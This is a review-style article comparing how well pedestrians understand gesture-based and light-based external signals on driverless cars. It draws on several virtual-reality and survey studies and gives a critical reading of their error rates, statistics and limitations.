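# Gesture signals and light signals from driverless cars: how well pedestrians understand each

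## The signals, the messages and how understanding is measured

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is any device on the outside of a car that shows other road users what the car is doing or will do. Designers have proposed many eHMIs for driverless cars, to replace the wave, nod or glance that a human driver can give a pedestrian. Some copy human gestures, with a hand drawn on a screen, a pair of moving eyes or a dip of the car's body. Others use lamps, coloured bands of light, words or symbols. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) dates the first known patent, filed by Google, to 2013 and the rapid growth of research to 2018. Companies now run driverless cars on public roads with anything from roof-mounted displays to no added signal.

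### What a pedestrian needs to know

A pedestrian at a crossing without traffic lights needs to know whether an approaching driverless car has detected them and whether it will yield, meaning stop and let them cross first. A car may detect a pedestrian and still drive on. *It Must Be Gesturing Towards Me* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a car might need to do this because, if driverless cars always gave way, people could step out in front of them at will and bring traffic to a standstill. Designers therefore need a signal for "I am not stopping" as well as one for "go ahead". Misreading a non-yielding car is the more dangerous mistake, because the pedestrian walks in front of it, whereas someone who misreads a yielding car only waits a little longer than necessary.

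Pedestrians already get most of their information from vehicle motion cues, meaning what they infer from a car's speed, braking, distance and position without any added signal. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) covers 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, observed at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich in late 2017. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights. Drivers gestured in 19 (4%) of the 475 cases where observers had a usable record of the driver's hands. The team also questioned 144 pedestrians just after they had crossed. In Leeds and Athens, they had relied much more on the vehicle than on the driver, and about half had used no information from the driver. Only 14 people answered in Munich, too few to show a difference either way.

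Eye contact is harder to measure. Lee and colleagues dropped it from their checklist after a pilot because observers could not tell for certain whether it had occurred. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) reports that most people say they make eye contact with an approaching driver before they cross, but that they generally cannot see whether the car has a driver. One explanation it offers is that pedestrians infer the driver's intention from the car's motion and then believe they saw the driver.

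Gestures do have a use, particularly where the right of way is unclear. The sites in the three European cities had speed limits of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expected more gesturing on slower roads and in deadlocks, where somebody has to go first. Evidence from the United States is consistent with this. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) examined video of everyday driving in which drivers yielded to pedestrians. Gestures were more common where the right of way was ambiguous than where rules settled it. Drivers used them to sort out who should go, and pedestrians used them mainly to say thank you. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) similarly reports that more than 90% of pedestrians showed their intention through attention, mostly by looking towards the vehicle, while nods and hand gestures appeared in 15%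 of cases, as a response to something the driver had done.

So an average over all encounters is a poor guide to how much a gesture helps in the awkward ones. These often occur when a car begins to slow. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that deceleration can mean that the car is yielding, approaching with caution, or uncertain. An added signal, if it helps at all, should help in these moments.

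### How the signals carry meaning

A gesture signal takes its meaning from human body movement, posture, face or gaze. The most literal version is a hand. Chang and colleagues, working in China, assembled a library of everyday gestures, sports movements, traffic-control signals and sign language, and a panel of six researchers cut it down to four gestures for yielding and four for non-yielding. The panel rejected gestures that were too small to see, too local or possibly rude, such as the "OK" sign, which can offend in parts of Italy. Other designers have built mechanical arms, smiling car fronts and nodding figures. Another large group of designs uses eyes. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), a digital display on the car shows a pair of animated eyes. If the eyes look towards the pedestrian, the car has noticed them and it is safe to cross; if they look away, the pedestrian should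 wait. The design uses one signal for both whether the car has seen the pedestrian and whether it is safe to cross. This keeps it simple but leaves no way to express "I have seen you and I am not stopping".

The car's body can also make a gesture, for example by dipping at the front as a person might bow. Ordinary braking is informative because it is part of stopping, but it is not a gesture in this sense, since the car could leave out a bow and still stop in the same place. The distinction is less clear when engineers exaggerate a normal manoeuvre, such as by making the car brake early and hard so that people notice.

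A light signal has no such source. It conveys its message only through the colour, position or animation of lamps or light bands. Colley and colleagues used a typical example, a cyan band around all four sides of the car that pulses slowly when the car is going to yield. People have to learn that slow cyan pulses mean "after you". Red and green are a partial exception, because people already associate them with stopping and going from traffic lights.

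Text or symbol displays are screens or projections that show words, icons or a crossing pattern, such as zebra stripes projected onto the road in front of the car. To understand them, a person has to know the language or the convention, which most adults in a given country know.

This classification sorts signals by the source of their meaning and ignores the hardware. A waving hand on an LED panel is a gesture signal, although it is made of light, because pedestrians recognise the hand and know from dealing with people what a wave means. A mechanical arm making the same wave would keep that meaning. A plain light band shows nothing recognisable, and changing its colour or rhythm may change or remove its meaning. Text on the same panel is a third kind of signal, since pedestrians read it. If a study found that pedestrians understood the word "WALK" better than a drawn hand, it would therefore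 not show whether they understood a pulsing light band better than the hand. Studies that group all signals except gestures as "conventional" obscure this difference, so the comparison of gestures with text has to be kept separate from the comparison of gestures with abstract light.

Messages also differ in content. An instructing message tells the pedestrian what to do ("walk"), while an informing message describes what the car will do ("stopping"). In *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter call the first kind egocentric, because it takes the pedestrian's point of view, and the second allocentric, and they note that there is no agreement on the right wording. Pedestrians sometimes prefer instructions, but the earlier reviews that Tran and colleagues compared mostly favour informing messages, on the grounds that people misunderstand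 them less and that an instruction meant for one pedestrian may be wrong for another. Lee and Domeyer (2026) report in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* that guidance from the International Organization for Standardization also opposes giving advice, because a car cannot account for everything else on the road.

A beckoning hand is almost inherently an instruction, while a pulsing light band normally gives information. If pedestrians understand one better than the other, the reason may be the form of the signal or the type of message. A fair test would give the same message in both forms. This is possible because lights can also give instructions, as the light strip in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* does with green for "cross" and red for "wait".

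### How researchers measure understanding

Studies repeatedly use four measures of understanding. The error rate is the share of encounters in which a participant misjudged what the car intended. Response time is the time a participant takes to decide, or to start crossing, after a signal appears. Rated clarity is how easy the participant says the signal was to understand, usually on a short numerical scale. Observed crossing is what people do when the car approaches, in a simulation or on a street.

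Chang and colleagues' experiment, run in Beijing in August 2023, is an example of these in practice. They analysed data from 31 participants, who sat wearing virtual reality headsets and held down a button to walk. Each participant met each design three times, giving 93 encounters per design. After each crossing, participants said aloud whether the car had intended to yield and rated how difficult it was to understand, from one to five. The software recorded how long they looked towards the car, how long they let go of the walking button and any collisions. The procedure affects the results. For example, participants earned extra money if they hesitated for less than five seconds in front of a yielding car, which rewards a quick decision. And because the question came after the crossing, some people reported what the car had done instead of what they had believed beforehand, so the error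 rate may leave out mistakes that appear in the collision count.

A signal's error rate also needs to be compared with the error rate for a car that shows no signal. With two possible answers, guessing would produce about 46 errors over 93 encounters, but participants in Beijing made only 16 when the yielding car showed no signal. A signal that also led to 16 errors would look far better than guessing, even though it added nothing to what participants could tell from the car's motion. Tests also need to include non-yielding cars, because participants who take every signal to mean "go" will score perfectly on yielding ones.

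Response time can also be a misleading measure of understanding. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment in Germany by Lau and colleagues (2024), who put 31 participants in headsets and compared an animated yielding signal with a static signal and no signal. People crossed earliest with the animated signal and trusted it most. The researchers then put the same signal on a car that did not yield. Three of the 31 crossed unsafely with the animated signal, while nobody did so when the non-yielding car carried the static signal or no signal. Response time alone would put the animated signal well ahead, but the people who stepped out in front of the moving car were also responding to it. Researchers call the general danger overtrust, which means relying on a signal so much that one stops checking whether the car is slowing.

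Ratings can also mislead when participants are asked about only one message, because they may rate the same signal just as highly for a conflicting one. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier test, from 2019, in which participants judged a pulsing light with a fast sound to be the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

Safe crossings are little evidence that pedestrians understood a signal unless researchers also ask them, because someone who walks in front of a car that has visibly stopped may never have read the signal. This limitation applies even to the most realistic way of watching people cross, the hidden-driver study (also known as a ghost-driver or Wizard of Oz study), in which a concealed human drives a car that looks driverless. Passers-by behave naturally in these studies because they do not know that they are in an experiment.

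### Three positions

Supporters of gestures argue that people have used waves and nods at crossings all their lives, so nobody should need to be taught them. A gesture between two people also has a direction, so when a driver looks and waves at someone, that person knows who is meant. A light band shines at everyone, and *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) cites an experiment by Dietrich and colleagues in which pedestrians could not tell whether an undirected light was for them or for other road users. This uncertainty is called recipient ambiguity. A drawn hand may have the same problem because, on a flat screen, it faces the whole street. Chang and colleagues list doubt about the recipient among the reasons people misread the weaker gestures in their study.

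The case for light is more practical. Light bands are cheap, need no common language, work from every side of the car and can inform without seeming to give orders. Colley and colleagues, most of them at Ulm University in Germany, tested a cyan band in virtual reality with 40 participants, who took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in turn. Compared with a car without a signal, the band made them feel safer, trust the cars more and report less mental effort. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't show how the band performs against other signals, and the researchers tested only cars that yielded. Supporters of light can also cite turn signals and brake lights, which, as Tran and colleagues recall, began as optional additions to drivers' hand signals and later became standard. The analogy is limited because those lamps had one fixed code on every car, which the new light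 signals lack. Earlier reviews call standardisation particularly urgent for light because people must learn what it means.

A third group thinks that motion cues suffice and that added signals matter little. De Winter and Dodou (2022) survey the arguments for and against in *External human–machine interfaces*. Sceptics argue that motion already dominates pedestrians' decisions, so the missing driver leaves no real gap, that the variety of designs creates dilemmas nobody can resolve, and that every extra signal competes for limited attention. Supporters argue that people say they want the signals, and that the signals could replace eye contact, correct misperceptions of a car's speed or braking, and convey things that motion cannot, such as whether the car is driving itself. Lee and Domeyer, reviewing a decade of work, still regard the need for such signals as unclear.

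The sceptics address a slightly different question from the other two groups. A pedestrian may understand a signal perfectly and gain nothing from it because the car is plainly stopping anyway. Evidence that pedestrians rely mainly on the car's motion in easy encounters therefore does little to settle whether a gesture or a light is better in hard ones. It does mean that experiments must separate the effect of the signal from that of the motion before their error rates can be used to judge the signal.

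### An uneven body of research

Tran and colleagues give the fullest picture of what researchers have studied. They searched four databases in July 2025, checked the reference lists of earlier reviews and ended with 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, of which 563 deal mainly with external interfaces. They sort those 563 papers more by device than by where the signal's meaning comes from, so their categories only roughly match the kinds of signal described above.

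| Concept in the review | Count | Nearest kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 163 | Light signals |
| Display | 153 | Mostly text and symbols; possibly some drawn hands or faces |
| Human-like features | 47 | Gesture signals, chiefly eyes and emotional expression |
| Projection | 37 | Symbols, such as paths and zebra crossings |
| Shape or motion | 7 | Gesture signals, such as mechanical arms |

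Light is three times as common as human-like features and shape or motion combined. Most of the human-like features are eyes and emotional expressions, so hand gestures, which most people would think of first, have had very little study. Ordinary vehicle motion has had much more attention, with 88 papers. Few papers cover some of the conditions that matter most for gestures: 13 examine whether a signal can address a particular person, 10 examine culture, and 10 examine driverless cars in service or tests on real roads. The figure for culture may be somewhat low, because the team coded such topics from titles and abstracts and read only English-language work. Germany accounts for 173 publications, China for 44 and Japan for 43, counted by the first author's institution.

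Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis to calculate the average advantage of each kind of signal, but decided against it. Studies defined measures with the same name differently, and their settings ranged from virtual reality to public roads. Many papers also left out effect sizes or reported only qualitative findings. Pooling these results would have produced an average biased in ways that nobody could trace. The decision seems right, because results depend so much on details such as a cash reward for not hesitating. There is therefore no single figure comparing gestures with lights, and readers have to compare the two within individual experiments.

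Instead of pooling results, the team compared the conclusions of 55 earlier reviews and taxonomies. These agree that pedestrians and driverless cars need some form of interaction, that a signal should be easy to understand and cause no stress, and that something should reassure pedestrians as eye contact would when the car's motion leaves doubt. They disagree about whether this requires a dedicated device. They also disagree about the form of the signal, and the findings on this conflict at nearly every level. Some studies find that pedestrians prefer advice to information about the car, while others find no effect. Messages about the car's intention often do better than messages about what it has detected, but not always. Few studies directly compare different kinds of signal, and their samples are small.

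Results conflict partly because the methods differ. Virtual reality experiments tend to clearly favour external signals, while studies with physical prototypes or hidden drivers give mixed results. The measures differ too, since laboratory studies record reaction times and accuracy, while studies in real traffic often rely on ratings. When a signal does well in a headset and poorly on a street, it can be hard to tell whether the setting or the measure caused the difference.

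## Hand gestures against coloured lights in virtual reality

The most direct comparison of hand gestures with coloured lights is the Beijing experiment by Chang and colleagues, which showed the same 31 people both kinds of signal on the same simulated car, as well as cars with no signal. It tested both yielding and non-yielding messages. When the car was going to stop, participants misread most of the gestures less often than the light. When it was not going to stop, the gestures as a group did worse than the light, and one of them led people to walk in front of the car.

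### Eight gestures and one pair of lights

The panel that screened the gesture library sorted the gestures by meaning, merged near-duplicates, and then removed unsuitable ones, including any with too much detail. The eight that remained were the ones experts expected to work, so their average result is weak evidence about gestures in general.

The researchers gave the gestures numbers, not names. Judging by how they and the participants describe them, four invited the pedestrian to cross:

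- The approval sign was a one-handed gesture that participants connected with praise or "OK".
- The go-ahead wave was a hand moving back and forth. One participant called it the gesture drivers use most.
- The "please" gesture was a large, courteous movement.
- The walking gesture was a small movement that looked like a person walking.

The other four told the pedestrian to wait:

- The T-sign comes from sport, where it asks for a pause or marks a technical foul.
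- The officer's palm is a signal that traffic police use.
- The "no" wave was a moving hand that closely resembled the go-ahead wave.
- The refusal sign was a large gesture that people associate with rejection, errors or warnings.

The researchers designed one light signal per message, combining features that had done well in earlier studies. Each signal was a flashing strip, red for non-yielding and green or cyan for yielding. The paper uses both colour names for the yielding light, and the difference matters because only green recalls a traffic light.

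### The crossing task

Each participant made 36 crossings in random order, three per design, while seated and using a button to walk. The team had first tried letting people stand and walk, but lack of space and discomfort made the full session too hard to complete. Participants could not be injured by stepping out in front of a virtual car, so the collision counts are useful for comparing signals but are weak evidence of how often people would be hit on a street.

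The design's strength is its control of the car's motion. Every car appeared on the left at 43.2 km/h, held that speed for two seconds, slowed to 14.4 km/h over the next two, and held that speed for another nine. A non-yielding car then continued through the crossing at the same speed, while a yielding car braked to a stop four metres before it. The signal started as soon as the car appeared, so for 13 seconds and roughly 76 metres, participants could predict what the car would do only from the signal. The researchers appear to have told them this, since one participant recalled the explanation and admitted to judging by speed anyway.

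Besides the bonus for not hesitating long in front of a yielding car, participants earned one for getting past a non-yielding car successfully. They would therefore have missed a bonus by always waiting or always rushing.

Participants judged the car's intention only after crossing, which is the study's weak point. When cars gave no signal, nothing distinguished a yielding car from a non-yielding one for the first 13 seconds, yet participants gave the right answer in about 82% of those encounters. Most of them must have learned it by watching the car stop or drive on. The error counts therefore probably understate how often people misread each design at first, and they may hide part of the difference between designs.

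### When the car yielded

| Signal on the yielding car | Errors in 93 encounters | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval sign | 7 | 7.5% |
| Go-ahead wave | 2 | 2.2% |
| "Please" gesture | 1 | 1.1% |
| Walking gesture | 1 | 1.1% |
| Green or cyan light | 7 | 7.5% |
| No signal | 16 | 17.2% |

Participants made 11 errors in 372 encounters with the four gestures, or about 3%, compared with 7.5% for the light and 17% for no signal. Seven of the 11 errors involved the approval sign, which did no better than the light.

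Chang and colleagues report a chi-square test across all six designs (31.4, p < 0.001), which shows that the error rates were not all the same, but not which signals differed. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, can compare two signals at a time. It gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both signals were equally clear. That probability is about 0.06 for the best gesture against the light (one error against seven), about 0.06 for all four gestures against the light, and 0.17 for the go-ahead wave alone against the light. For the light's advantage over no signal, it is 0.07. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the experiment shows convincingly that the best gestures were clearer than no signal, but leaves some doubt about whether they were clearer than the light.

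Even these figures are too generous, because the best gesture was picked from four after the results were in, whereas only one light signal was tested. The test also treats the 93 encounters as independent, although they came from 31 people who met each signal three times. Someone who takes the light for decoration at one crossing may well do so at the next two, so one misunderstanding can be counted three times. The published totals do not show how many people made the seven errors with the light, which could be anywhere from three to seven. A sign test would avoid this problem by comparing how many people made more errors with the light and how many made more with the gesture. Depending on how the errors were spread among people, it could give a probability anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.6. The researchers' own chi-square test also treats encounters as independent, although they did allow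 for repeated encounters when they analysed ratings and times.

### When the car did not yield

The results for non-yielding cars need more careful reading because the paper reports them inconsistently. It has one row of errors and one row of collisions.

| Signal on the non-yielding car | Row printed as errors | Row printed as collisions |
|---|---|---|
| T-sign | 11 (11.8%) | 12 (12.9%) |
| Officer's palm | 12 (12.9%) | 17 (18.3%) |
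| "No" wave | 23 (24.7%) | 29 (31.2%) |
| Refusal sign | 8 (8.6%) | 7 (7.5%) |
| Red light | 11 (11.8%) | 7 (7.5%) |
| No signal | 17 (18.3%) | 13 (14.0%) |
| Four gestures together | 54 of 372 (14.5%) | 65 of 372 (17.5%) |

The paper reports a chi-square of 28.049 for errors and 12.638 for collisions, but these values don't match the rows of its table. If all six designs were equally clear, the 82 events in the first row would be spread evenly, at 13.67 per design. Chi-square is the squared difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count and summed over all designs, for encounters with and without an event. The first row gives 12.64, which the paper reports for collisions, and the second row, with 85 events, gives 28.05, which it reports for errors. So either the row labels or the two test results are swapped.

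The paper's text does not settle which row counts collisions and which counts errors. It cites 29 misunderstandings for the "no" wave, a figure from the row labelled collisions, and eight for the refusal sign, a figure from the row labelled errors. The researchers also remark that collisions could outnumber errors, but that is true of three of the six designs on either reading, with a different three each time.

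Whichever row contains the errors, the four gestures together did worse than the red light, with rates of 14.5% against 11.8% in one row and 17.5% against 7.5% in the other. The first gap could easily be chance, but the second is unlikely to be (p is about 0.02), again on the generous assumption that all encounters are independent. The best gesture, the refusal sign, roughly matched the light, with eight events against 11 in one row and seven each in the other.

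Much of the gestures' poor result came from the "no" wave, which people misread more often than they misread a car with no signal. One participant took it as an invitation, crossed at once and was surprised to be hit. Participants also hesitated less in front of this car than the others, because they walked out before it arrived. The other three gestures had an event rate of 11.1% in the first row, about the same as the light, and 12.9% in the second, higher than the light's 7.5%.

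With both messages combined, the full set of gestures appears about as good as the light, at 8.7% against 9.7% using the row printed as errors, or 10.2% against 7.5% using the other row. But the gestures did better than the light only on cars that were going to stop, where mistakes matter less, and did worse on cars that were not. A designer could avoid the worse result by choosing the refusal sign, but would need to know in advance that it works, and the experts who screened the gestures had not excluded the "no" wave.

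Testing only one light design limits the conclusion in the other direction. Testing four gestures per message showed how much gestures can differ, but the experiment could not show whether lights vary as much. A slower pulse or a different colour might have led to fewer errors or more. A fairer comparison would have screened several lights in the same way as the gestures, then compared the best of each.

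### Effort, time and practice

When the car yielded, participants found the light, the go-ahead wave, the "please" gesture and the walking gesture easier to understand than no signal, and they spent less time watching the car and hesitating. Chang and colleagues found no significant difference between these three gestures and the light in difficulty, observation time or hesitation time, though with 31 participants the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest one. The approval sign was no easier to understand than no signal.

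All five signals on yielding cars made participants feel less in danger, including the one they struggled to read. One participant said that a gesture was reassuring even when its meaning was completely unclear. Feeling safer is therefore poor evidence of understanding, and a reassuring signal on a car that isn't stopping could lead pedestrians to trust the car too much. Wristband recordings of skin response and heart rate showed no difference between designs.

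For non-yielding cars, participants rated the T-sign, the officer's palm, the refusal sign and the red light as easier than no signal, but only the officer's palm and the refusal sign significantly shortened their watching time. On average, they found the red light about as hard to understand as the "no" wave, although they misread it far less often. The wave gave people a definite but wrong impression, whereas someone who is unsure about a red light can stay on the pavement.

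Between the first and third encounters, participants rated the light as significantly easier and spent less time watching the car. By the third, they watched the car for less time with the light than with any other yielding signal. The walking gesture also improved with repetition. The go-ahead wave needed the least watching of any signal at the first encounter, but more later. These results fit the idea that familiar gestures start with an advantage that lights can make up. However, people hesitated least with the light even at the first encounter, perhaps because they recognised a traffic-light colour. The published error counts combine all three encounters, so they do not show whether the light's seven errors came mostly from the first. If most came from the first, people in a city who saw the same light every day would soon make fewer errors.

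### Whom a signal addresses

After the crossings, the researchers interviewed participants for up to half an hour, played back recordings and asked them to explain their mistakes. Many of the explanations involved uncertainty about whom a signal was meant for. One person could not tell whether the light was instructing pedestrians, showing the state of the car or warning other drivers that it was about to brake, and said these readings would lead to opposite decisions. Another wondered whether the light was decoration. Red was a particular problem because cars already have red brake lights. Most participants said they knew at once that a gesture was for pedestrians. One said, "I know it must be gesturing towards me, but the lights may not be."

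Other research has also found that light signals can leave pedestrians unsure whom the car is addressing. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), a review, describes a study of several light signals in a shared space, a street without separate areas for cars and walkers. Most participants noticed the signal but did not assume it was for them, even though only one pedestrian was present. Pedestrians can also make the more dangerous mistake of acting on a signal meant for someone else. In a 2021 experiment with two pedestrians and four signal designs, described in *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), yielding messages that addressed nobody in particular made participants more willing to cross even when the car was stopping for the other person. Seeing the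 car slow down does not settle whom it is yielding to, because, as Lee (2024) points out in *Hello, Is It Me You're Stopping For*, it may be slowing for a queue further ahead.

Gestures had only part of this problem in Beijing. One participant, who was looking at the car from an angle, thought the officer's palm faced somebody else, and another did not believe that the approval sign was for pedestrians. But the test was easy because each participant crossed alone. The experiment shows that people recognise a gesture as a message to a pedestrian, but not whether two people on the same kerb would know which of them it was meant for.

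### Gestures with more than one meaning

Chang and colleagues argue that it does little harm for a gesture to have several everyday meanings if they are related. The go-ahead wave can also mean "get out of the way", but in both cases the pedestrian should move. The T-sign can mean "pause" or "technical foul", and both suggest stopping. The meanings of the "no" wave are less closely related, because it can also mean "hello" or "goodbye". It also used the same basic motion as the go-ahead wave, and participants said the two were hard to tell apart from a distance. Several suggested that a signal to wait should be still.

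By contrast, participants rarely saw the walking gesture in daily life, and one found it silly and childish, yet they misread it only once in 93 encounters. It had no competing meaning, and its movement matched what the pedestrian was supposed to do. Familiarity, which supporters treat as the main advantage of gestures, seems to help only when the familiar meaning is the intended one.

A later survey found a similar overlap in gestures from pedestrians to cars. Clérigo, Schrapel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs*, asked 124 people, mostly young and mostly in Portugal, to choose gestures to accompany three spoken commands to a driverless car. About 85% of the choices were the expected ones. Most of the rest were close in meaning, such as a two-handed emergency stop in place of a single raised palm. But four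 people paired "go ahead" with the stop gesture. One respondent's comment suggests they may have thought the command was addressed to a pedestrian, in which case the car should stop. The survey changed the order of the gestures between questions, so some of the odd choices may be slips. Still, Clérigo and colleagues name the same two sources of ambiguity that emerged in Beijing, overlapping meanings and doubt about who is being addressed. Overlapping meanings are less of a problem for lights, which have fewer existing meanings, though red brake lights still caused confusion.

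### Politeness and the follow-up survey

People also react to how polite a gesture seems. The go-ahead wave was among the clearest signals in the experiment, but one participant felt that it was hurrying people, and another felt forced to cross. Participants described the lights as emotionless, which some people might prefer to being hurried. One participant cared about the car's attitude only when the car was giving way.

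To reach a wider public, Chang and colleagues followed the experiment with an online survey in mainland China. They collected 394 questionnaires and analysed the 353 that were valid. Respondents watched moving images of the gestures, compared them in pairs and used sliders to judge which was clearer, more familiar and more polite. They also judged how much each quality mattered. The researchers used these comparisons to calculate weights, a method known as the analytic hierarchy process. A gesture's total score is the sum of its scores on the three qualities, each multiplied by that quality's weight.

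Among the yielding gestures, the go-ahead wave ranked first, scoring best on clarity and familiarity but less well on politeness. It was followed by the "please" gesture, the approval sign and the walking gesture. The non-yielding gestures ranked in the order T-sign, refusal sign, officer's palm and "no" wave. People over 25 gave most weight to politeness and younger people to familiarity, which is why older respondents tended to favour the "please" gesture and younger ones the go-ahead wave. The evidence on older people is limited because only 51 respondents were over 45, while 58% were between 19 and 25.

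The "no" wave finished last in the survey, as it had in the experiment. But survey ratings did not always match performance. Respondents ranked the walking gesture below the approval sign, although participants in the headset had misread the approval sign seven times and the walking gesture once. This may be partly because respondents were choosing the best gesture for a given message, so they already knew the intended meaning, which a pedestrian would not.

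The survey included no lights, so it can rank the gestures against one another but not against lights. The evidence for that comparison comes entirely from the experiment's 31 participants, all long-term residents of northern China aged 18 to 55 who had used virtual reality before. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gestures may not suit other countries.

### A waving robot against a green man

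A wave did much worse in an earlier headset experiment. In *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians' Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019), 32 people crossed in front of a virtual car with one of three displays or none. One car had a robot in the windscreen that waved from side to side when the car was going to stop. Another showed a green walking man on its front grille for "cross" and a raised yellow hand for "wait". The third had a smiling front. Participants physically walked during the experiment, and nobody had explained the displays to them.

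Participants made only one error in 512 crossings, so the error rate could not separate the designs. In that case, a participant stayed put in front of a stopped car with the waving robot. Nobody stepped out in front of a car that kept going. Compared with a car whose display was off, participants decided 1.85 seconds sooner with the green man and 0.94 seconds sooner with the wave, and the difference between the two displays was significant. Holländer and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for repeated crossings by the same person, which the Beijing error tests did not. Participants rated the green man and yellow hand 4.5 out of 5 for how understandable they were, and the robot 2.6.

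In this comparison, a symbol did better than one particular wave, and no abstract light was involved. The green man gets its meaning from pedestrian crossings, and the yellow hand is itself a gesture that has become a traffic sign. The comparison was also uneven. The robot had no gesture for "wait", since it showed only its face when the car was not stopping, and the researchers concede that its wave was perhaps too simple and too fast to recognise. Many people also wave a hand from side to side to say hello or goodbye, the same overlap that misled participants in Beijing.

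The green man also made participants more likely to step into the road before the car had stopped, which matters for safety. They did so in 42% of the crossings where the car yielded, compared with 11% for the wave and 8% with the display off. They understood the symbol well enough to act on it without waiting for the car to stop. The car in this experiment always did what its display indicated, so trusting it had no bad consequences.

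## Laboratory tests of faces, nods, eyes and virtual drivers

The waving robot was one attempt to put a substitute driver behind the windscreen. Other researchers have tried animated heads, smiling car fronts and eyes that turn towards the pedestrian. Nodding has produced some of the best results, but the main evidence comes from people who saw only a face on a monitor.

### How people read a nod

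Rouchitsas and Alm (2022), in *Ghost on the Windshield*, tested an animated head that they want to display on the windscreens of driverless cars. Its gaze would show whom the car had detected, and its expression would show whether the car was going to stop. They recruited 30 people in Sweden, 14 of them Swedish and most with a background in engineering. Each participant stood 80 cm from a monitor, watched the head for about a second and a half, and then clicked "Cross" or "Not cross". Participants could replay the animation and take as long as they liked to answer. Each person saw every expression 40 times, on a male and a female character who looked either at them or away.

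The researchers told participants that the face would show whether the car had detected them and what it planned to do, but did not explain any of the expressions. They also gave no feedback, so participants could not learn the meanings from their mistakes. A smile or a nod meant that the car would yield, while an angry face, a surprised face or a head shake meant that it would not. A neutral face or puffing cheeks meant that the car was simply driving on, so the right answer to those was also not to cross.

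| Expression | Correct answer | Accuracy, eyes on participant | Accuracy, eyes turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod | Cross | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| Smile | Cross | 76.0% | 73.0% |
| Angry face | Not cross | 96.2% | 96.5% |
| Surprised face | Not cross | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Head shake | Not cross | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Neutral face | Not cross | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Cheek puff | Not cross | 86.8% | 86.7% |

When a neutral face looked at them, participants chose to cross about 18% of the time. A smile raised that figure to 76% and a nod to 96%, while each of the three non-yielding expressions cut it to less than 4%. High accuracy on the non-yielding expressions is therefore less impressive than high accuracy on the nod, because most participants chose not to cross even when the face was neutral.

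The difference between the nod and the smile was significant (p = 0.008), and the test result suggests that a few people made most of the errors with the smile. The F statistic compares the average gap between responses to two signals with how much that gap varies from person to person. If all 30 participants had occasionally misread the smile, their gaps would have been similar and F would have been in the hundreds. It was 8.2, about what one would expect if six or seven people refused to cross almost every time the face smiled and everyone else almost always crossed. By the same reasoning, one person probably made nearly all the errors with the angry face.

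So the smile was probably clear to most people and consistently meant something else to a minority. Rouchitsas and Alm suggest that someone can smile out of friendliness without intending to give way, whereas a nod implies agreement. They regard both gestures as widely recognised across cultures, although a nod can mean "no" in some countries.

These accuracy rates may not hold on a street. The head almost filled a 24-inch monitor, and at 30 metres it would look nearly 40 times smaller. The nod was also slight, two dips of only four degrees. The researchers acknowledge that distance, speed and poor light could make the expressions harder to read. But they add that accuracy might be higher on a real car, because pedestrians could use its braking to interpret an ambiguous face.

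### A nod meant for somebody else

In half of the trials, the character looked eight degrees to the participant's right, as if addressing someone standing there. When it nodded in that direction, participants still chose to cross 93.7% of the time, almost as often as when it looked at them. Gaze direction had no significant effect for any of the expressions.

Rouchitsas and Alm predicted this and counted "Cross" as correct, reasoning that a car that stops for one of two people standing side by side has also stopped for the other. They present the result as the first evidence that a display on a car can help two pedestrians at once. But the researchers neither showed participants a second pedestrian nor mentioned one. If the car had been nodding to somebody further along the street, or to another driver, the right answer could have been to wait, and the 93.7% of answers counted as correct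 would have been wrong.

Participants probably noticed where the eyes were pointing. In a preliminary test, 15 other people identified both expression and gaze with an average accuracy of 98.6% when the eyes were turned away. The researchers therefore argue that a face can clearly single out one pedestrian. But in their main experiment, people who could presumably tell that the nod was for someone else still acted on it, which weakens the practical case for using a face this way. The researchers could not rule out that some participants ignored the eyes, because the expression alone was enough for the task.

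Light signals can also confuse people when somebody else is present. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a 2021 experiment by Wilbrink and colleagues, who used light patterns on the windscreen and explained them beforehand. Participants were less willing to cross when they could see another pedestrian than when they were alone with the car, because they were unsure who the signal was for. People who saw the nod, by contrast, mostly went ahead. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they don't support the idea that a gesture's direction prevents people from acting on a message meant for someone else.

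### Faster decisions with smiles and angry faces

The same two researchers measured decision times as well as accuracy in a 2023 experiment, *Smiles and Angry Faces vs. Nods and Head Shakes*. They used the same male and female characters, which looked straight at the participant and smiled, looked angry, nodded or shook their heads. Participants decided faster when the character smiled or looked angry than when it nodded or shook its head.

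One likely reason is that people can recognise a smile from a still image, but a nod only from movement. In the 2022 animations, the head dipped and rose twice in 1.13 seconds, so each nod took nearly 0.6 seconds. Until the head started to rise, a viewer could have mistaken the nod for a glance downwards. If the 2023 animations were similar and timing started when the head began to move, some of the delay came from the gesture itself and not from difficulty understanding it. A car at 30 km/h covers almost five metres during one of these nods, so a display would need to start a nod a little earlier than a smile.

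Emotional faces may also prompt a quicker reaction. People tend to approach smiling faces and keep their distance from angry ones, perhaps before they have thought about what the car will do. However, the researchers attributed similar effects to nods and head shakes in their 2022 paper, so this explanation works only if emotional faces have a stronger effect.

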